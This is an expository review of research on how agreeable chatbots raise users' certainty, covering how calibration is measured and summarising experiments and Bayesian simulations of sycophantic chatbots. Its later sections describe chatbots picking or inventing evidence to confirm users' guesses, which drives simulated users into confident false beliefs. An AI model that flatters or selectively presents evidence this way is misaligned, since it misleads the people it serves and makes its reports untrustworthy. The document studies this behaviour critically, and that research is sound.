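According to Tormala and Rucker, Luttrell and colleagues (2016, 2020) found that certainty made attitudes last longer when people had little ambivalence and fade sooner when they had a lot. Similarly, research on survey questions in 1989 found that people with ambivalent attitudes were more easily swayed by changes in context when they considered the issue important.

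### Who would be harmed by unwarranted certainty

Suppose two people both rate their support for the congestion charge at 5 out of 7, and flattery from a chatbot raises each person's certainty from 60 to 90. The first sees almost nothing wrong with the charge, while the second sees a lot wrong with it but more that is right. If the amplification hypothesis holds here, the added certainty would make the first person less likely to change their mind when new figures show that the charge has not reduced traffic, so they may keep a mistaken view. It would make the second person easier to persuade, whether with accurate figures or a misleading advertisement.

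These effects could cancel out. A researcher who gave both people a later counterargument and averaged the results might conclude that the chatbot had no effect on openness, even though it had changed both people. DeAngelis did not measure ambivalence, so her finding could in principle reflect such a mixture, but probably few of her students were torn, because most strongly opposed higher fees.

A chatbot could also change how ambivalent someone is. If it gives the second person five arguments for the charge and none against, they may come to see the question as one-sided and become more certain, as the first person is. Clarkson and colleagues' experiments varied ambivalence and certainty separately, but a sycophantic conversation might change both at once. The experiments also used new attitudes to a stranger and a shop. Ambivalence and certainty may be harder to change in attitudes held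 for years.

### Advocacy and the search for information

People who are more certain of their attitudes are generally more willing to speak up for them. Tormala and Rucker review studies that link certainty to signing petitions, making phone calls, giving money and trying to persuade others. A conversation that makes someone more certain could therefore affect people who never took part in it.

Cheatham and Tormala (2015) found that both parts of certainty, clarity and correctness, predicted whether people wanted to share their view, but only correctness predicted whether they wanted to persuade others of it. In experiments, telling people that others agreed with them, which raises their sense of being correct, made them keener both to share and to persuade. Having them state their attitude repeatedly, which raises clarity, made them keener only to share. So if a chatbot merely helps someone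 work out what they think, they may share that view more without trying to persuade others.

Doubt can lead to advocacy too. Gal and Rucker (2010) had people write about an attitude that mattered to them, using either their usual hand or their other hand. Those who used their other hand felt less certain of the attitude and then wrote longer messages to persuade others, apparently to restore their confidence. Cheatham and Tormala (2017) suggest that both findings fit a J-shaped curve, in which advocacy is most common at very high certainty, falls at moderate levels and rises somewhat at very low ones. In their research, people wrote more arguments and more judgmental ones on issues they felt certain about, and hedged and asked questions on issues they felt uncertain about.

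Strong arguments can make people less inclined to advocate for their own side. Akhtar and colleagues (2013) gave people either strong or weak arguments for a position they already held. Those who read the weak arguments were more likely to advocate and had more to say, because they thought they could make a better case themselves. A chatbot that makes a strong case for the user's side might therefore leave them surer but less inclined to speak up, though none of these studies tested this.

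When people pass on an opinion, they may not convey how certain they are. In another of Rucker and Dubois's experiments, participants in chains of four each read a message about a hotel and wrote their own for the next person. The opinions stayed favourable or unfavourable along the chain, but expressions of certainty and doubt faded.

People who feel certain usually read new information less carefully than people who feel uncertain, though Tormala and Rucker note exceptions. People who feel knowledgeable also tend to be less interested in learning more. A user who leaves a chat feeling that they have covered the subject might not check what the chatbot told them.

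However, lower certainty doesn't always make people more open. Sawicki and colleagues (2011) let people choose what to read about an issue. When the material was unfamiliar, less certain people more strongly preferred information that supported their own side, probably because it could make them more certain. Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) found that people who were confident they could defend their attitudes were more willing to look at opposing information, and changed their minds more when it was compelling. This kind of confidence is different from certainty that the attitude is right.

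### What to measure alongside certainty

To predict what a rise in certainty will do, researchers need to know how ambivalent the person is, which an ordinary scale from oppose to support doesn't measure. A person who marks the midpoint may be indifferent or strongly torn, and people who lean to one side can be torn too. Snyder and Tormala (2017) used thirteen descriptions of a person, each with twelve traits in a different mix of good and bad. Readers felt most ambivalent when seven traits were good and five were bad, a mix that many of them would probably rate as mildly favourable.

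One solution is to ask separately how good and how bad someone thinks the congestion charge is. Researchers can also ask how torn the person feels, since people with equally mixed reactions don't all feel equally conflicted. It would also help to ask how much the issue matters to the person, because certainty and importance predicted different things in the voting research.

Changes in stance also affect behaviour unevenly. Bechler and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate their attitudes to candidates for the US Congress from 1 to 9 and later asked how they had voted. Moving from 4 to 6, across the midpoint, was associated with a large difference in voting, and moving from 6 to 9 with little difference. A chat that moves someone from 6 to 7 may therefore affect their vote less than the change in rating suggests. If a chat leaves their rating at 6 but makes them much more certain, it may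 affect how they respond to the next argument more than the unchanged rating suggests. Researchers can test openness and action directly, rather than rely on stated intentions, by giving participants a counterargument a week later and an actual petition to sign.

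## How calibration is measured

Greater certainty is mainly a problem when people are surer than they should be. Researchers test for this using factual questions with known answers.

In the standard experiment, participants answer questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. Someone who is only guessing should say 50%. The researcher checks which answers are correct and compares the results with the probabilities.

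### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

To be well calibrated, a person's confidence has to match their accuracy at every level of confidence, not just on average. Overconfidence is a cruder measure:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

A negative result means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose someone gives half their answers at 50% confidence and half at 90%, and gets 70% right in each half. Their average confidence equals their accuracy, so their measured overconfidence is zero, even though their confidence is 20 points too low on the first half and 20 points too high on the second.

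Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly but is very overconfident. Conversely, someone who says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right.

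### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both calibration and discrimination. For each answer, the researcher takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), squares it, and then averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

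Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains. The researcher first groups the answers by stated confidence. Suppose a person gives N answers in total, of which n are in a particular group. Call the confidence in that group p, the share of the group that is right a, and the share of all N answers that are right A. Then, adding up over the groups:

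- reliability = sum of n(p − a)² / N
- resolution = sum of n(a − A)² / N
- uncertainty = A(1 − A)
- Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error, so despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution measures discrimination, and is high when the person's accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. The split into these three terms is exact when all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, and approximate when a group covers a range such as 80% to 90%.

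Expected calibration error uses the same groups but doesn't square the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum of n|p − a| / N

The vertical bars mean that the gap counts as positive in either direction, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

### Ten answers before and after a chat

Suppose someone answers ten questions, gets six right and gives 60% confidence each time. After a chat, they give the same ten answers with 90% confidence in each. After a different version of the chat, they also keep all ten answers, but give 90% confidence for the six right ones and 50% for the four wrong ones.

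| | Before: all at 60% | After: all at 90% | Alternative: right at 90%, wrong at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 60% | 90% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 30 points | 14 points |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.106 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
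| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Before the chat, each right answer contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and each wrong one 0.6² = 0.36, which average to 0.24. Afterwards, the person takes the same side on every question, but the six right answers contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. The score worsens by 0.09, all of it from the reliability term, which is the square of the gap between 90% confidence and 60% accuracy.

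*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* suggests that useful forecasts should have a Brier score below their uncertainty. The person's Brier score is 0.33 and the uncertainty is 0.24, so they would score better by answering 60% to every question.

The alternative chat also leaves the person overconfident, by 14 points, and every measure of calibration in the table is worse than before the chat. But the Brier score falls to less than half its earlier value, because confidence now separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If the person acted only on answers they were 90% confident in, they would make no mistakes. A researcher who looked only at overconfidence would conclude that the chat did harm, while one who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that it helped, and miss that the person is still 50% confident in four answers that are all wrong. A study therefore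 needs at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination.

The uncertainty term is a further problem when a chat changes a person's answers. If the person went from six right answers out of ten to nine, uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and the Brier score would improve by 0.15 even if reliability and resolution stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by asking everyone for the probability of the same fixed claims, whichever answer they favour. Uncertainty then depends on how many of the claims are true, which a chat can't change.

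### Measuring discrimination on its own

Psychologists also call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" (metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking). The obvious measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that this also depends on how readily a person gives high ratings. A person who, out of modesty, marks every answer "low confidence" will show no correlation, however well they can recognize their own mistakes.

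Fleming and Lau describe another measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve. The researcher picks a cut-off, such as 80% confidence, and works out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. Plotting one share against the other for every cut-off gives the curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. General overconfidence doesn't affect it. The area is 0.5 for both the 60% and the 90% versions of the ten answers, and 1 for the alternative version.

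The area tends to be larger when people are better at the task. Someone who guesses between two options will be right about half the time and can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. A chatbot that taught people more about a topic could therefore increase the area without making them better at judging what they know.

Meta-d′ lets researchers separate how well people judge their own answers from how well they do the task. They first estimate d′, which is how well a person can tell the two options apart. They then use the person's confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would have produced those ratings if the person had used all the available information to judge their answers. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence reflects all of that information. If it is 70% of d′, they lost 30% of the information when rating their confidence.

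The ratio depends more on performance than researchers long thought, as Servajean and Servajean acknowledge, and it suits questions with two possible answers and roughly constant difficulty. It also needs a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean gave each language model they tested at least 10,000 items per task, which is hardly possible with a person. The area is simpler and more practical for a short quiz after a chat, provided that researchers also report accuracy.

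### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that psychologists have used the word for three different things:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three.
- Overplacement is thinking that you did better compared with other people than you did.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers often test for it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90% sure contains it. If the ranges contain the right number much less than 90% of the time, they are too narrow.

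To compare the three, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Participants gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. These were the averages after they had taken a quiz but before they saw the answers:

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
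| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. On easy quizzes, they did the reverse.

Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Before a quiz, people expected to score a little over 5. After a hard quiz, they sensed that they had done badly but weren't sure how badly, so their estimate fell between their expectation and their true score. They knew even less about how others had done, so their estimates for others stayed closer to 5. Anyone who combines a prior expectation with imperfect evidence will make these errors, so overestimation on a hard quiz doesn't prove bad reasoning.

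Their theory doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges that should have contained the actual score about 90% of the time did so 73% of the time.

A person can therefore show one of the three kinds without the others, and which one a study finds depends on what the researcher asks. A study that only asked chatbot users whether they knew more than most people about a difficult topic might find them modest, even though they overestimated how much they knew.

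Confidence in single answers, as in the ten-answer example, mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overrates both their performance and the accuracy of their belief. Asking people to estimate their total score as well can help, and the two measures may give different results. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) describes a study by May in which psychology students got 72% of questions right. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, which was 9 points too high, but they estimated that they had got only 63% right, which was 9 points too low.

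### Hard questions and random error

People usually look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In two-answer quizzes, the switch happens when people get about 75% of the answers right. Brenner and colleagues call the effect "hardly surprising", because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so anything that lowers accuracy raises overconfidence unless confidence falls as much.

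Chance can produce part of the effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, imagine four groups whose average confidence is 75% and who would get 75% right on a very long quiz. On the actual quiz, two groups happen to get 80% and two get 70%. The 70% groups look 5 points overconfident and the others 5 points underconfident, although all four are perfectly calibrated.

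The ends of the scale add to this, because a person who is certain can only err downwards when they put a number on their confidence, and a person who is guessing can only err upwards. In data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for chance and the ends of the scale, the fall was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

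Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed how random error can make calibrated people look biased. Suppose someone gives 200 answers, and their private judgments are perfectly calibrated, at 60% for half the answers and 80% for the other half. When they report their confidence, they add or subtract 10 points at random. They will report about 50 of the 80% answers at 90%, and look overconfident because only 80% of those will be right. They will also report about 50 of the 60% answers at 50%, and look underconfident because 60% of those will be right.

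This is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme reports are extreme partly by accident. Researchers who group answers by their true probability of being right, and then average the reports, can get the opposite impression from the same data. Brenner and colleagues reply that average confidence minus overall accuracy doesn't depend on the grouping. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70% in the 200 answers, so this measure correctly shows no overconfidence. However, errors at the ends of the scale can also distort the average.

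The main danger in chatbot studies is omitting a control group. If researchers picked the people who looked most overconfident on a first quiz, had them talk to a chatbot and tested them again, many would look better calibrated even if the chat had done nothing. A control group that took both quizzes without the chat would show the same improvement. Both groups should also get equally hard questions, because harder questions after the chat would make the chat look harmful.

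### Too few answers

Ten answers are enough to illustrate the formulas but far too few to measure a person's calibration. Someone who is perfectly calibrated at 60% will get exactly six out of ten right only about a quarter of the time. Chance alone will give them an average reliability of 0.024, more than a quarter of the loss in the example. With 100 answers at 60%, the average would be 0.0024.

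The four wrong answers at 50% show the same problem. Someone guessing between two options gets all four wrong one time in sixteen, so they may have been right to say 50%.

Using more groups makes this worse because each contains fewer answers. In the extreme case, where every answer has its own confidence level, each group is either 0% or 100% right and resolution looks perfect, whatever the person knows. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) divided language models' forecasts on 300 questions into ten groups. One model, Kimi-K2, had only two forecasts between 40% and 50%. Neither event happened, so the group had a gap of 47 points between forecast and outcome.

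Wider groups contain more answers, but then their boundaries matter. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used five groups in an experiment where people judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Because people like to round to the nearest 5% or 10%, many reports could fall exactly on a boundary. The researchers therefore calculated each measure twice, with those reports in the upper group and then in the lower group, and averaged the results. According to the paper, estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments. A study with a shorter quiz can pool answers from many people, though some people's overconfidence may then cancel out others' underconfidence.

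### Getting honest and comparable reports

People may report more confidence than they have to look knowledgeable, or less to look modest. Researchers can discourage both by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected payment when they report their actual confidence.

The Brier score is a penalty that people can expect to minimise by reporting their real confidence. Someone who is 60% sure of each answer can expect a score of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.33 if they say 90%. In general, misreporting adds the square of the difference between stated and real confidence to the expected score. If researchers penalised the gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) instead of the square of that gap, the same person could expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so they would do better to exaggerate.

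In practice, a proper scoring rule can give people only a weak incentive to report their confidence honestly. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, participants could win $4, and their chance of winning was 1 minus their Brier score. Participants who were 60% sure of each answer would have lost 36 cents on average by reporting 90% throughout, and 4 cents by reporting 70%. A proper scoring rule also rewards people for reporting their confidence honestly without making that confidence more accurate. The paper cites earlier research in which such rules did not improve calibration.

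Researchers must also make sure that people understand what the number refers to. Nel asked models to answer yes or no and then give their confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. GPT-5.2, one of the models Nel tested, gave a figure below 50 only once in 300 questions. Yet only 40% of the questions resolved as yes and it answered 65% correctly, so it must often have answered "no". It was most likely reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen.

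If so, scoring its numbers as probabilities of "yes" greatly exaggerated its calibration error, which Nel puts at 0.395. Its average confidence was 80%, so on this reading it was overconfident by about 15 points. People could easily make the same mistake, so a study can include a practice question to guard against it.

### How well calibrated people are without AI

Juslin and colleagues argued that the choice of questions produced much of the overconfidence that psychology textbooks have often treated as a general human failing. Quiz writers like surprising facts, such as Rome being further north than New York. Most people reasonably guess the opposite because Rome is warmer.

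One review covered 130 sets of results from general knowledge quizzes in which each question had two possible answers. In 95 of the sets, the researchers had picked the questions by hand or hadn't explained how they chose them. Average confidence in those sets was 73% and accuracy was 64%, so people were overconfident by 9 points. In the other 35, the researchers had drawn questions at random from a defined field, such as all large German cities. Average confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 72%.

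Brenner and colleagues had already objected that randomly chosen questions still produce overconfidence when they are hard. When researchers asked people which of two randomly chosen US states had the larger population, confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. In Brenner and colleagues' own experiment, students who predicted how other students had answered a personality questionnaire were 72% confident and 60% accurate.

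Juslin and colleagues compared hard quizzes on which people got about 65% of the answers right. Overconfidence was 10 points when the questions were hand-picked and 5 points when they were chosen at random. Part of that 5 may come from the statistical effects the paper describes. If a researcher finds that chatbot users are 9 points overconfident on a hand-picked quiz, the result is therefore not unusual, and the researcher needs to compare it with how people do on the same quiz without the chatbot.

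People do worse when they give a range. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, it does so as little as half the time.

People can also do badly on unfamiliar tasks. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the 300 participants were new to judging blood cells. Before they saw any AI predictions, they were right about 70% of the time, but almost half their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. Half the cells were cancerous, so uncertainty was 0.25. Reliability averaged about 0.065 and resolution about 0.055, which implies a Brier score of roughly 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

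## Mathematical models of how agreement produces certainty

Someone who reasons perfectly can become as overconfident as someone who reasons badly if a chatbot picks the evidence it presents to suit them. To show this, researchers have modelled an ideal user who follows Bayes' rule, changing their credence by exactly as much as the evidence seems to justify. The user's only mistake is to treat the chatbot's evidence as a fair sample of the world.

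### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

A bag of marbles can illustrate the argument in Batista and Griffiths. Suppose the bag is either mostly red (60% red and 40% blue) or mostly blue (the reverse). A user who can't see inside thinks there is a 60% chance that it is mostly red. They tell a chatbot their guess and ask it to draw marbles, putting each one back.

An honest chatbot ignores the guess and draws from the real bag. Each red marble multiplies the odds on "mostly red" by 3/2, and each blue one multiplies them by 2/3. After enough draws, the user becomes almost certain of the truth.

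A sycophantic chatbot draws from a bag that matches the guess. Batista and Griffiths assume that users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so out of 100 users with a credence of 60%, 60 guess "mostly red" and 40 guess "mostly blue". The first draw then works out as follows:

1. The chance of a red marble is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the chance of a blue one is 0.48.
2. Users who see a red marble raise their credence in "mostly red" to 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.52, or 69%.
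3. Users who see a blue marble lower it to 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.48, or 50%.
4. The average credence is 0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, exactly where it started.

The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. Write p(h) for the credence in a hypothesis before the draw, p(d|h) for the probability of seeing d if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) for the overall probability of seeing d. Then, adding up over everything the chatbot might show:

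average new credence in h = sum of [p(d|h) p(h) / P(d)] × P(d) = p(h)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, where P(d) is how often the user expects to see d. The second P(d) is how often the chatbot actually shows it. The two are equal because the chatbot draws from the users' guesses, which follow the users' credences. They cancel, and since the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1 over all d, only p(h) is left.

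For this result, Batista and Griffiths redraw the user's hypothesis from the user's credences in every round. To show what happens to one person, they instead keep the first guess fixed. Someone who guessed "mostly red" then keeps getting marbles from a mostly red bag, so their credence in that guess climbs towards 100% whatever the real bag contains.

For this ideal user, the two procedures produce the same range of outcomes. For example, the chance of two red marbles in a row is 28% under both. In the long run, about 60 of the 100 users become almost certain that the bag is mostly red, and about 40 that it is mostly blue. The average credence that it is mostly red is still 60%.

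A researcher who compared average credence before and after these chats would therefore find no change, even though every user had gone from a mild leaning to near certainty. If the bag is mostly blue, 60 of them are now almost certain of something false. To detect this, the researcher would have to measure how far each person's credence is from 50% and check whether it leans toward the truth.

Average credence stays constant only if users guess in proportion to their credences. If all 100 named the more likely bag, the chatbot would draw from a mostly red bag for everyone. Average credence would rise to 61.5% after one marble and keep rising. Real users may well guess this way, so a study could find a shift in average belief as well as a rise in confidence.

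### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 puzzle. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in total.

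The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions. These are the results for four of the five groups:

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
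| Ran the task with no instructions on choosing sequences (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule.

People who used the default chatbot became more confident but found the rule only a fifth as often as people who saw random examples. This fits the prediction. A random sequence such as 40-6-22 rules out "goes up by two", whereas 8-10-12 fits it. Examples that contradicted the guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they can still fit other wrong rules. For instance, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps".

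Random examples made people much less sure of their answers, lowering their average confidence by 56.8 points. The first and last ratings could be about different guesses, so people may not have lost that much confidence in any one claim. The fall also doesn't show that random examples made them worse off, because their confidence may have ended much closer to their accuracy. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, so the average must have started at 56.8 or higher and ended at 43.2 or lower, and 29.5% of the group had found the rule. The average can't show whether those who found the rule were too unsure of it.

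The default group had seen the same 2-4-6 before their first rating, so their confidence probably started at a similar level and ended above 60. Only 5.9% were right. This suggests they were overconfident by more than 50 points, and that most of this overconfidence was there before the chatbot chose any evidence. The chatbot's main effect was to leave the overconfidence in place when a fair sample would have removed it. The comparison is only approximate, partly because more people dropped out of the random group.

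Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the one told to confirm people's guesses. The results are compatible with this, but they counted two groups as equivalent if their discovery rates differed by less than 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide, since the default group and the group whose guesses were contradicted differed by only 8.2 points.

The puzzle also suits the paper's argument unusually well because people tend to guess a rule narrower than the true one, so examples that fit their guess can't expose the mistake. If the true rule had been "goes up by two" and someone had guessed "even numbers", random examples of the true rule would also have fitted the guess whenever they started with an even number. Participants spent a median of 5.4 minutes on an abstract game, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they discuss something they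 have believed for years.

### Simulated conversations

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations to see how often an ideal user ends up nearly certain of something false. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

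1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their credence. At 70% for "dangerous", they say "dangerous" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the true side.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. In an impartial round, it picks at random and reports accurately. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever would most increase the user's credence in the opinion they just stated, making something up if necessary.
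4. The user updates their credence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven rates from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user's credence in the false side ever reached 99%.

Each report favours one side by 3 to 2, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Reports for opposite sides cancel out. If the user hears twelve more reports for "dangerous" than for "safe", the odds of "dangerous" grow by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, which raises the user's confidence from 50% to 99.2%. Eleven more would raise it to only 98.9%.

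With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of reports favour the false side, and the chance that these ever outnumber the other reports by twelve is less than 0.8%. With a chatbot that is sycophantic in every round, 50% of simulated users became sure of the false side. Its reports don't depend on the truth about vaccines, so about half the users become sure of each side, depending largely on the opinions they state early on. Their average credence stays at 50%, much as it stays at 60% in the marble example.

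Even a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 10% caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. To separate the effects of sycophancy and falsehood, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, because its made-up reports didn't follow the user's opinion from round to round.

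### Choosing among true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals. Their simulated chatbot could report only true items but still chose the one that best suited the user. It produced fewer spirals than a chatbot that could make things up, but still significantly more than an impartial one, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

Suppose the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot has a true item that supports this unless both of its items favour safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6²). In a sycophantic round, it therefore supports the false opinion 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. With five items, it could do so 92% of the time. A real chatbot knows many facts about most topics, so a ban on falsehoods may restrict it less than it restricts the simulated chatbot.

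When the user states a true opinion, the chatbot's choice of facts also favours the truth. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, a user who gives each side a 50% chance still hears more evidence for the true side than for the false one. Once their credence in the false side passes about 71%, they state the false opinion often enough that the chatbot's choices push them further towards it. A user who starts at 50% passes that point once they have heard three more reports for the false side than for the true one. With these settings, at most about 15% of conversations end in a spiral.

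Checking this chatbot's statements one by one would reveal no errors, so an evaluation has to examine what a chatbot leaves out as well as whether its statements are true.

### Users who expect sycophancy

Another possible remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. In each round, the user revises their credence about vaccines and their estimate of the sycophancy rate together. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever they say, they start to discount its reports.

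Informed users had far fewer spirals. The chart of their results has an axis that runs only to 1.5%, while the axis for users who trust the chatbot runs to 60%, as the trade publication PPC Land points out. Informed users still spiraled significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. Spirals became less common at sycophancy rates of 60% and above, because such constant agreement is easy to detect. But users who detected it learned little about vaccines, and their confidence stayed near 50%.

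Chandra and colleagues conclude from these results that even a fully informed user remains vulnerable. They are right, but a rate this low is close to what good calibration allows, since about one in a hundred claims held with 99% confidence should be false. If the user's initial beliefs about the chatbot are accurate, including how likely each sycophancy rate is, they will on average reach 99% confidence in a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations. The informed user therefore becomes confident in false claims more often with some chatbots than with others but isn't overconfident in general, though real users rarely know this much about a chatbot.

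When the researchers combined both remedies, chatbots with sycophancy rates of 20% and above still produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot limited to true facts misled informed users more than a chatbot that made things up did, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers a more optimistic model, in which the chatbot has information of its own and shifts its message towards the user's view. Suppose one person expects a congestion charge to cut traffic by 20% and another expects no cut. The chatbot makes its own estimate, then adds 4 percentage points for the first person and subtracts 4 for the second. If both expect the shift, they can undo it and recover the same estimate. If they give that estimate as much weight as their own opinion, the gap between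 them shrinks from 20 points to 10. If neither expects the shift, the gap shrinks only to 14. They would end up further apart than they started only if the unexpected shift were more than 10 points in each direction.

In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions on tasks such as investing money or judging a policy, some after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Those who chatted also became more certain that they had decided well, by 0.16 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.13 on the others.

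This is evidence against the idea that a sycophantic chatbot must drive people apart. It also shows that people can become more certain while moving away from their initial leaning. Some of the extra certainty may have been justified, because answers to tasks with a correct answer also became more accurate. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, certainty still rose, but opposing groups no longer converged more than people who had no chat.

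### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their settings arbitrarily, but report that the general pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. The speed of a spiral does depend on the settings. If each item favoured a side by only 11 to 10, it would take 49 net items to get from 50% to 99%, instead of 12. The user in the model also treats every item as new, independent evidence. A chatbot's later arguments often repeat earlier ones in different words, and a careful person would give the repeats little weight.

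The paper cites tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025) for its estimate that a realistic sycophancy rate is 50% to 70%. But according to Batista and Griffiths, only 14.7% of cases in those tests involved a chatbot switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Neither figure directly measures how often a chatbot picks evidence to suit the user, so the simulations can't show how common spirals are among real users.

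The simulated world has only two possible states, so any evidence against one side supports the other. Real questions usually have answers in between. A worried user might conclude that vaccines are safe except for people with certain allergies, but the simulated user has no such option.

The model also assumes that nothing draws people back from an extreme belief. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a tendency to return to a more moderate view, so sycophancy can trap people only if its strength exceeds a threshold. In a version where neither side has an initial advantage and the threshold is 1, sycophancy at a strength of 2 leaves people at a credence of about 10% or 90%, while the ideal user continues towards complete certainty. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether people's confidence fades between chats, which neither paper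 measured.

Chandra and colleagues also do not allow their user to consult a doctor or look anything up. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, strong, genuine outside evidence can reverse a false belief, but this is harder when the chatbot selects true facts that match what the user already thinks.

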